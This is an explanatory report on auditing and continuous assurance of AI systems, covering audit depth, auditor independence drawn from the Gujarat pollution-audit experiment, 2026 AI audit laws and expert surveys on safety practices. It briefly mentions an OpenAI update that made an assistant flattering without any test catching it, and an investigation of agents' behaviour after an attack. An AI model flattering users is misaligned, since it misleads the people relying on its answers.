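The levels describe well how hard an auditor looked, but they are a much less reliable guide to how much an auditor will find, because nobody has yet measured how many faults an AAL-2 audit catches that an AAL-1 audit misses. A company's board could begin to find out by planting a few harmless faults and counting how many the auditors report.

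Some of the proposal's writers work for organisations that could gain from it, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Brundage works at AVERI, a think tank that promotes independent audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that AVERI does not aim to become the auditor itself, although it plans some pilot audits.

### Three speeds of review, and findings that lapse

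An audit of any depth goes out of date, and some parts of it do so faster than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest three speeds of review:

- Periodic reviews, once or twice a year, cover things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, how the company responds to incidents, and its safety culture.
- Reviews triggered by events follow a training run, a release or a serious incident.
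- Automated checks run all the time on whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour, the filter settings and the way people use the service.

The attack on Hugging Face led to an event-triggered review. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research examined what OpenAI's agents had done. The results appeared on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack. A yearly audit could easily have taken ten months longer to examine it.

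The auditor should also state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the service. If one of those conditions fails, the finding lapses or drops to a lower grade until someone has reviewed it. If the invented provider had passed such an audit in March, the finding that its assistant refuses harmful requests would have lapsed when the supplier replaced the model. If a review had restored it, it would have lapsed again when the engineer loosened the filter in June. When the schools arrived in September, any finding that the service suited its users would have been suspended, but only if the auditor had listed the users' ages as a condition. A finding about which staff can open conversations would have remained valid all year.

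It is hard to decide which changes should trigger a new review. The provider makes about 25 changes a week, more than any auditor could review, and there is no consensus yet on how large a change should be to require one. One workable rule would be to suspend a finding only if the system scores below a set limit on the short test run after each change. Under that rule, the replaced model would have led to a suspension, but OpenAI's flattering update would not have, because no test covered flattery.

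### Does continuous checking replace the audit?

APRA thinks many financial companies rely too heavily on occasional checks of their AI. In late 2025 it looked closely at AI in a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds, and on 30 April 2026 it published its findings in a letter to the industry. The companies relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which APRA considers "ill suited" to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few checked continuously for problems such as drift, bias or failing controls. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, so they often checked a system only after it was in use. APRA now expects companies to monitor AI continuously, and more closely where its use is more critical.

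The letter is good evidence of common weaknesses because APRA, a regulator, saw them first-hand, but it does not say how many companies APRA examined or whether anyone came to harm. Its criticism of dated findings is more convincing than its criticism of samples. The invented provider's daily test of 500 cases is also a sample, and it works well. A sample becomes a problem when it is out of date, for example when one taken in March is used to support a claim about September.

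Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with APRA but argues that continuous monitoring cannot replace audits. Someone has to check that monitoring software's reports about an AI system are right, and if another program does the checking, someone has to check that program too. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem and argues that the chain of checks has to end with a qualified, independent person who examines the evidence on a particular day.

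For example, the invented provider's automated grader passes 30% of wrong answers. Running it more often would not have revealed this fault, which the provider found only when it had experts mark some of the same answers.

Brown also relies on a technical specification for continuous auditing that the European standards body ETSI published in January 2026. A company following it first collects the requirements its system has to meet, turns them into measurements and thresholds, and then starts the automatic cycle of measuring and reporting. The people who will rely on the results review and approve the choice of measurements before the cycle starts, and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements.

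Brown founded and runs a company that sells AI audits, so this conclusion benefits the company. The argument for an initial review is sound, but the specification does not show that an outsider has to carry it out, and in one of its three modes the provider audits itself. Brown also expects to repeat the review, which takes weeks of work each time, less often than the automated measurements. That is realistic for a system that rarely changes, but the invented provider had three significant changes between March and September and might have needed a new review after each.

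### Internal audit

A provider can also employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. The EU Code of Practice requires something similar. Gomez and colleagues explain that, under Commitment 8, a signatory must make somebody responsible for assessing how well it manages systemic risk, and the board or an equivalent body must receive the results. The company can use employees or outsiders for this work.

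Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay current longer. Audits of governance cost the least and stay current longest, but a company can look well governed on paper while its safeguards fail. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited known security flaws that it had left unrepaired.

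Internal auditors know the company, can work on its most sensitive systems without data leaving the company, and can respond quickly. An internal auditor at the invented provider could have examined the loosened filter in the same week, but the outside auditor didn't arrive until December. A rapid review of an unexpected problem takes about six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. Yearly audits are the professional norm, and Gomez and colleagues suggest adding continuous automated checks for fast-changing risks.

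Outsiders have little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. An internal auditor who used to work on the safety team may also end up checking safeguards they helped design. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and controls how much each of them sees. They draw on professional standards and experience in other industries, and did not test the arrangement at an AI developer.

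External auditors can be too close to a company as well. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that placing auditors inside AI companies alongside the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A sensible arrangement would have internal auditors check often and in detail, and external auditors repeat a random part of those checks before relying on the rest.

### Early tests of a third-party method

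Very few people have tested an AI assurance method and published the results. Kim and colleagues built one for outside assessors and tested it on two real systems. The assessor first identifies who was responsible for each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring in use. After interviewing those people and collecting data, code and documents, the assessor rates each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate ratings for the process and its results.

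The assessor then gives the system as a whole one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor had too little access to judge, which gives a company a reason to cooperate. The others mean the system falls short of basic expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or follows best practice.

One of the two systems was a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed the project partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the tool's intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never put the tool into regular use, and an assessment at the planning stage might have saved most of the money spent on it.

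The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed, a user of the system, wanted to know how the model affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Three teams had worked on the system over time, and some knowledge of it was lost when people left. Auditors can't interview people who have left, which is another reason to start early.

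These tests show that structured interviews can reveal real problems. They are weak evidence for the method as a whole, because the researchers tested only the interview half and did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. The researchers had also based the ratings partly on what they learned about the document tool, so finding faults in that tool was not an independent test. Nobody compared the method with a simpler one or checked whether the organisations later improved. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, helped fund the work.

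Six practitioners also commented on the method after a ten-minute presentation. They mostly found it clear and complete, although one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI and another found it too high-level. One practitioner, a lawyer at a large car company, doubted that it would be used much and could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

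## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditors

In December the invented provider's auditor rejected both of the provider's claims and refused to soften the wording. The provider had chosen and paid the auditor, so it can choose a different one next December, as the auditor knew when writing the report.

An audit firm paid by the provider it audits can have a financial reason to soften an adverse report. Suppose the firm earns €200,000 a year from the provider and hopes to keep the work for five more years. If it thinks an adverse report has a 50% chance of losing it the client, reporting honestly would cost it €500,000 on average. If it softens the report instead, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, and the damage to its reputation would cost it €2 million. Softening the report would therefore cost only €100,000 on average, so a firm that cared only about money would do it.

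A second auditor who rechecked a random fifth of all reports would raise the expected cost of shading to €400,000, which is still too little to deter it. But if an outside body assigned the auditors, the firm would no longer lose work over an adverse report, and even the 5% risk would make honesty the better choice. The provider would then have to offer a bribe of more than €100,000 to get a good report. With both measures, the bribe would have to exceed €400,000.

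Most auditors are more scrupulous than this, and few will invent a result. The greater danger is that they repeatedly give a paying client the benefit of the doubt, for example about whether a ticked box counts as a test.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this comes from factories. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator.

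The scheme had safeguards: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things:

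- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the 24,000 that the other plants reported paying on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

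Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. The approximate percentages below are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' published estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
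| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors had reported most plants as just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne dust, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the rechecks, only 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were above the limit. Some misreporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' dust readings still in that band, compared with 14% of rechecks.

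Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. So the improvement in Gujarat did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. Changing the incentives changed what the same firms reported, although Duflo and colleagues cite earlier writers who thought that auditors can't be impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

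Plants under the new rules also became cleaner, though the evidence is weaker. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated drop. Duflo and colleagues argue that these extreme readings are genuine because those plants had bad records.

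The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They can't tell which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it separately. Two years is also too short to learn whether the colleges would eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked.

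### How much of this applies to AI

The conflict of interest certainly applies, and it is not limited to Indian factories. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency appeared to have more business at stake.

AI assessors may find it especially hard to stay independent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* notes that many are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. An assessor that takes no money can still depend on a company for access, since it can't publish much about an internal model it isn't allowed to see. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research writes that losing official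 relationships with AI developers would be unfortunate but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. It probably would threaten an organisation whose whole purpose is to assess internal models.

Partial safeguards were not enough in Gujarat. Certification, limits on repeat work and penalties for false reports were all in force before the experiment, yet 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. Several of the AI laws described below rely on much the same tools.

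The rechecks are harder to copy. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. For the invented provider, a second auditor could do this for some claims and not for others:

- **Records.** A second auditor can draw another 59 change tickets and look for test results. This is close to a recheck in Gujarat.
- **Test scores.** A second auditor can repeat the dosing test, but the provider makes about 25 changes a week, so the assistant may differ by then. The provider would have to keep a working copy of the version that the first auditor tested.
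- **Judgements.** If an auditor concludes that a residual risk is acceptable, nobody can measure whether that is right. An inspector can only read the working papers and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

A 20% recheck produced plenty of comparisons because there were hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 audit firms. With six frontier developers each audited once a year, rechecking a fifth of the audits would mean about one recheck a year. Rechecking a fifth of the claims in every audit would be better. An auditor who had reported five claims too favourably would then have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them rechecked.

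Random assignment every year also suits a one-day factory visit better than an AI audit, which might require months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing. A three-year term set by an outside body would give the auditor time to learn, and the company still couldn't dismiss the auditor for an unfavorable report.

The plants cleaned up because a regulator read the reports and could cut off their electricity. The regulator was also willing to have its own scheme tested, and according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, it approved the changes under study and had people on the study team. No AI regulator has yet run such an experiment. If nobody acts on AI audits, making them more truthful may change very little.

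### Remedies

Five remedies recur in proposals for AI, most of them borrowed from financial auditing.

| Remedy | How it could work | What it leaves unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The auditor lists every payment, shareholding and job offer linking it to the company | Readers don't know how much to discount the findings |
| Cooling-off periods | The auditor does no consulting for the company for a year before and after the audit, and its staff can't take jobs there | The auditor still hopes the company will hire it for the next audit |
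| Pooled payment | Companies pay into a fund, and an outside body chooses and pays the auditor | Somebody has to protect that body from lobbying |
| Accreditation | A public body licenses auditors who show that they are competent | A competent auditor can still be biased |
| Inspection | A public body repeats parts of audits and can fine or ban auditors | Inspectors need scarce skills and the same access as the auditors |

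Only pooled payment with outside assignment removes the motive to please the client, but it is also the rarest arrangement. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Congress chose inspection instead. In 2002, after a series of scandals, it put the auditors of listed companies under an oversight body that decides who may do audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the securities regulator also argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but it was not adopted.

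The remedies interfere with one another when there are few auditors. If only five firms in the world could audit a frontier developer, a cooling-off rule might exclude two because they did consulting for it last year. If a third had reached its limit of consecutive audits and a fourth were busy, a random draw would have only one possible result. A regulator might do better to begin with disclosure, outside payment and rechecks, which don't shrink the pool, and to tighten the exclusions as more firms enter the market.

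### Two audit laws already in force

New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring algorithms since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

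*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

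Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department in charge. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff used the kind of recheck used in Gujarat, looking at the same companies again, and found at least 17 potential cases.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor can't have done related non-audit work for the platform in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to do any in the 12 months after it. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the report isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow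 the recommendations or justify not doing so.

The first reports came out in late 2024 and gave separate conclusions on individual duties, so the public could see where an auditor thought a platform fell short. No employer's bias audit in New York offers anything comparable. But the platforms still choose their auditors, and under the detailed rules they also give them the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. In July 2024, months before the first reports were public, the Commission announced its preliminary view that the social network X had broken the Act. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. It is hard to establish whether the audits have made platforms safer, because every platform above the threshold has to have one and there is no control group.

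### The mandates of 2026

Legislators in three American states passed measures on AI audits in 2026, and the White House obtained a voluntary promise.

| Measure | What it does | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Enacted in 2026 |
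| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study how to license IVOs | A bill could follow in early 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies promise to hire an external auditor | By 31 December 2026 |

An IVO is a body that a government designates or licenses to audit AI systems or their developers.

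Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in early July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit duty. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose, and compares it with the Digital Services Act.

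The developer must retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks, as DLA Piper quotes it. The auditor's report must state whether the developer complied and make recommendations. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* adds that the law sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Publication lets customers and other auditors criticise a lenient report.

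The audit has two weak points. The developer picks and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The audit also checks the developer against its own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass more easily, although the law requires the framework to cover cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company.

The first Illinois audit reports may not appear until the second half of 2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face, if an audit at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels takes several months. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to use the time before 2028 to work out how their compliance programmes for the three states can fit together.

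California and Virginia are instead starting by deciding who may audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the two Californian laws work together, one producing standards and the other a register of auditors. The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones, so it is not a neutral judge of their prospects. A register makes it possible to strike off a bad auditor, but the record of Gujarat's certified auditors suggests it will do little about bias unless somebody also checks registered auditors' work.

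There is no federal AI audit law. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. At the end of September, however, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump instead reached an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four points include independent audits, internal controls and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

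The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety" (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

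These promises come a year before the Illinois audits, and they cover Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor is probably the easy part, since four of the six companies had already let METR examine internal models in its pilot exercise. Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor, which will favour firms that the companies already know.

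The phrase "monitor model safety" is a little worrying too. Someone who monitors a company's models every day becomes one of the company's safeguards, and an auditor should check whether those safeguards work. If the same firm does both, it audits itself. The companies could avoid this by having their internal teams do the monitoring and using the auditor only to check those teams.

### Objections to compulsory audits

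One objection is that there aren't enough auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Trump made a related point when defending the accord, saying that it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. If a law demands more audits than competent people can do, companies will buy cheap audits, which in Gujarat were often fabricated.

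Supporters of audits reply that demand for audits will create a supply of auditors. This is plausible for firms that check records, but less plausible for the few specialists who can test a frontier model, because AI developers want to hire the same people. The European think tank interface proposes that the EU and its member states fund some of the supply through grants and competitions, and build up government testing bodies. Illinois's long delay before the first audits also helps if somebody uses the time to train auditors.

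A second difficulty is the lack of agreed standards. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Without a standard, a company can shop around for an auditor with an easy test, and an honest auditor can't prove that a rival was lenient. California's working groups may eventually help. In the meantime, auditors can check many things without new evaluation methods. They can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether its list of changes is complete, and a fault like the invented provider's 100 missing tickets would count under any standard.

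Others object to private firms making public judgements. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release affects millions of people who have no say in choosing the auditor. This is a good reason to have different bodies gather the evidence and make the decision. An auditor can report that a safeguard stops 80% of attacks, and a legislature or regulator can decide whether 80% is enough. The Illinois audit roughly follows this division, but the state sets no limit on risk, so the company decides how much is acceptable.

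The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep private auditors honest. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. But Andersen approved those books even though it had a great deal to lose. Duflo and colleagues similarly conclude from recent American history that reporting doesn't stay reliable without oversight, even in a market with a few large, well-known firms.

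The last objection is that a lenient audit could be worse than none, because customers may stop asking questions once they read that a service has passed an independent audit. The usual answer is that the alternative is no better. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described a status quo in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

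The evidence from Gujarat gives some support to both sides. Under the old rules, the regulator's staff believed the audits were unreliable and mostly filed them without acting, so the false reports probably deceived few people there. But the reports let everyone appear to have a working system for more than a decade, until independent measurements showed how far the auditors' figures were from the truth. An AI audit law could require similar checks at modest cost by setting aside part of each audit fee to pay an independent party to repeat some of the work.

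## Comparing the practices: what each finds, how soon and at what cost

Money spent on rechecking an audit can't pay for an analyst or test questions, so a provider has to decide what each practice is worth. The table below compares all five practices for the invented provider. Delay is the time between the start of a failure and when somebody notices it, and the costs are rough yearly figures.

| Practice | Failures it can find | Delay | Independence from the provider | Running cost | Evidence that it works |
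| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security monitoring | Stolen keys, break-ins, misuse by customers | Minutes to weeks | Low | 8,760 hours to keep one person on watch | Moderate: it finds real attacks, but nobody knows how many it misses |
| Staff training | Few directly, though staff may report scams and mistakes | Minutes, if somebody reports | Low | 2,000 hours for a one-hour course | Good evidence of a small effect |
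| Continuous evaluation | Worse answers, weaker refusals, a replaced model | Hours to weeks | Low, unless outsiders run the tests | About 600 hours, plus computing | Moderate: it works for faults that the tests cover |
| Risk assessment | Harms that no test covers, safeguards too weak for new users | Weeks to months | Low | About 640 hours | Weak |
| Independent audit | Missing records, unfair tests, false claims | Months to a year | Moderate if the provider chooses the auditor, high if an outside body does | €200,000 fee, plus staff time | Good for factories, weak for AI |

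The invented provider's year is a reasonable test of the second column because many different things went wrong. A short test on every change would have caught the replaced model and the loosened filter within a day. The provider needed a new risk assessment when the schools arrived, and it took an auditor to find the 100 changes without tickets. None of the five practices caught the misread dosing entries before a child went to hospital.

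Unlike the other practices, training mostly prevents failures instead of finding them. It can help failures be found sooner if staff learn to report what they notice, although the phishing trials didn't show that training increased reporting.

The shortest delays in the table are the least certain. A rule for detecting stolen keys might raise an alert within minutes, but one of the thieves Anthropic described used a key for about three weeks.

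Monitoring costs so much because somebody has to be available at night and at weekends, since criminals can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours. Covering every hour of the year takes about five people, even though reading the alerts takes only about 560 hours a year. The evaluation figure assumes that experts mark 50 of the automated grader's answers a day, at two minutes each. The risk assessment figure assumes that four people spend a week on it every quarter. Brundage and colleagues note that audits cost more at higher levels of assurance, so €200,000 may buy only modest assurance.

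Strong evidence in the last column can still show a weak effect. Training is the best-tested of the five practices, but the large randomised trials mostly found a small benefit or none. There is little evidence on risk assessment, because SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on their documents and did not measure accidents. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors report more honestly under better rules, but nobody has repeated it with AI.

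### How experts rank the practices

Direct evidence is scarce, so researchers have asked experts for their opinions. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from leading AI developers, universities and civil society to complete a survey. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what those developers should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

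A year later, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts to a survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) and got 76 complete responses. They asked whether each of 27 measures would reduce four types of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Each range in the table runs from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

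| Practice | Schuett and colleagues: average rating | Uuk and colleagues: share who thought it effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security monitoring | 1.7 (monitoring systems and their uses) | 51–84% (monitoring inputs and outputs) |
| Staff training | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Continuous evaluation | 1.7 (tests for dangerous abilities after release) | Not on the list |
| Risk assessment | 1.9 before release, 1.1 for treating big updates like new models | 70–86% before release |
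| Independent audit | 1.8 for models, 1.3 for governance | 62–87% for models before release |

Risk assessment and model audits rank slightly ahead of the other practices, but mainly as checks before release. The statement closest to continuous assurance was that developers should treat significant updates like new models and repeat the risk assessment. It was among the less popular statements, and nearly 14% of those who rated it disagreed. The experts may have thought it impractical for companies that change their models often, but the survey did not collect their reasons.

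The 2023 survey also does little to separate good practices from better ones, because only 4.5% of its 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Employees of AI developers agreed more strongly than academics, with average ratings of 1.54 and 1.16. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the agreement. People can easily support "third-party model audits" when nobody has specified who pays, what the auditor may see or what happens after a bad result.

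Uuk and colleagues went further and told respondents to suppose that each measure was legally required, properly carried out and supervised by a capable regulator. Those assumptions suit a question about a measure's potential, but they exclude the problem seen in Gujarat, where auditors misreported many readings even though a court had ordered the audits. The survey also left out cost. Its most popular measure was sharing reports of incidents and security threats, at 70–91%, and nearly two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits among their ten preferred measures. Only 8% of the sample came from industry, where people might have known more about the practical difficulties.

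In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 of 515 invited experts rated 105 areas of research for importance and for what an extra $10 million could achieve in two years. Monitoring of AI agents came fourth, with scores of 4.67 and 4.22 out of 5, and tests for dangerous abilities took several of the other top places. But only nine experts rated agent monitoring, and three or four rated each area above it. A high score may also mean that a practice is underdeveloped, not that it already works well.

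Gekker and colleagues produced two rankings, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness. Fourteen workshop participants scored importance, seven other experts scored effort, and researchers counted the existing projects in each area. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness are very different. Protecting AI systems with secure hardware while they run scored 42.73 for importance but 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. A shared library of security guidance scored only 8.75 for importance but ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29. Work on protocols for auditing AI companies scored well on both (36.83 and 1.74), though three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells audits.

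Even the importance scores depend on the researchers' choice of scale. Participants gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Suppose ten people all give one project a 4, while nine give another a 3 and one gives it a 5. The first project has the higher average on the original scale, 4 to 3.2, but the second has the higher average after the conversion, 10.9 to 10, because the single 5 becomes 100.

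The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi survey between September and November 2025. In a Delphi survey, the same experts answer anonymously several times and see the group's answers before each new round. The experts thought that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the number fell to five. Because the study ranked risks, a provider can't use it to decide whether to spend more on monitoring or on an audit.

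The Delphi study did not address that question and could not have settled it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". Experts can agree on a measure because they have seen it work, or because they have all read the same recommendations. Testing and auditing are common in those recommendations. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found this category in 12 of 13 documents, where it made up 15% of all the measures listed, but warns that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance.

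### Insurance claims and certificates

Insurers have records of what went wrong, which the surveys lack. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected 18 studies that compared real organisations' security measures with what later happened to them. Two measures consistently performed best. The most effective was reducing the attack surface, meaning the number of places where an outsider could try to get in, for example by closing unused network ports. The second was installing security updates quickly.

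In a 2023 analysis by Marsh, an insurance broker, firms that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off functions they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. For the next best measure, the figure was 2.92. The insurer Coalition found that customers using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to claim. Woods and Seymour both list Coalition as an affiliation, so they have a professional interest in this type of data, but studies by others also report their two main findings.

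Both measures prevent break-ins, but neither is one of the five practices, which mostly find out whether prevention has failed. A later Marsh ranking is more relevant. Computer Weekly explains that Marsh compared thousands of firms' self-assessments with their claims histories, and that its 2023 and 2025 results aren't really comparable. According to Risk Academy's *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*, software that detects attacks on individual computers came first in 2025, followed by logging and monitoring, awareness training with phishing tests, and incident planning. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) emphasises incident planning because firms that regularly drill their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber incident.

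Third place is surprisingly good for training, which changed behaviour little in most of the randomised trials. Careful firms tend to do many sensible things at once, so a simple comparison of firms with and without one practice also includes the effects of the others. Suppose half of all firms are careful, of which 80% hold drills and 8% have an incident each year. The other half are careless, of which 20% hold drills and 10% have an incident. Even if drills are useless, 8.4% of the firms that hold them will have an incident, compared with 9.6% of the rest. This is a relative difference of 12.5%, almost the same as Marsh's figure.

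Drills may still be useful, but the figure would look much the same if they weren't. Woods and Böhme warn in general terms in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious. The evidence on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, includes an example. Firms that used it were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% against 81%), although a phone code doesn't help a firm recover its files. These firms were probably better prepared in other ways.

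How well a firm implements a measure also seems to matter more than whether it has one. In a Microsoft study, multi-factor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's 2023 analysis of whole organisations, it made the least difference of 11 measures. This may be because firms leave some accounts unprotected, or because Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that in Marsh's newer data, how well firms deploy basic controls now distinguishes them more than whether the controls are present. An auditor who checks only whether each control exists would miss how well it is deployed.

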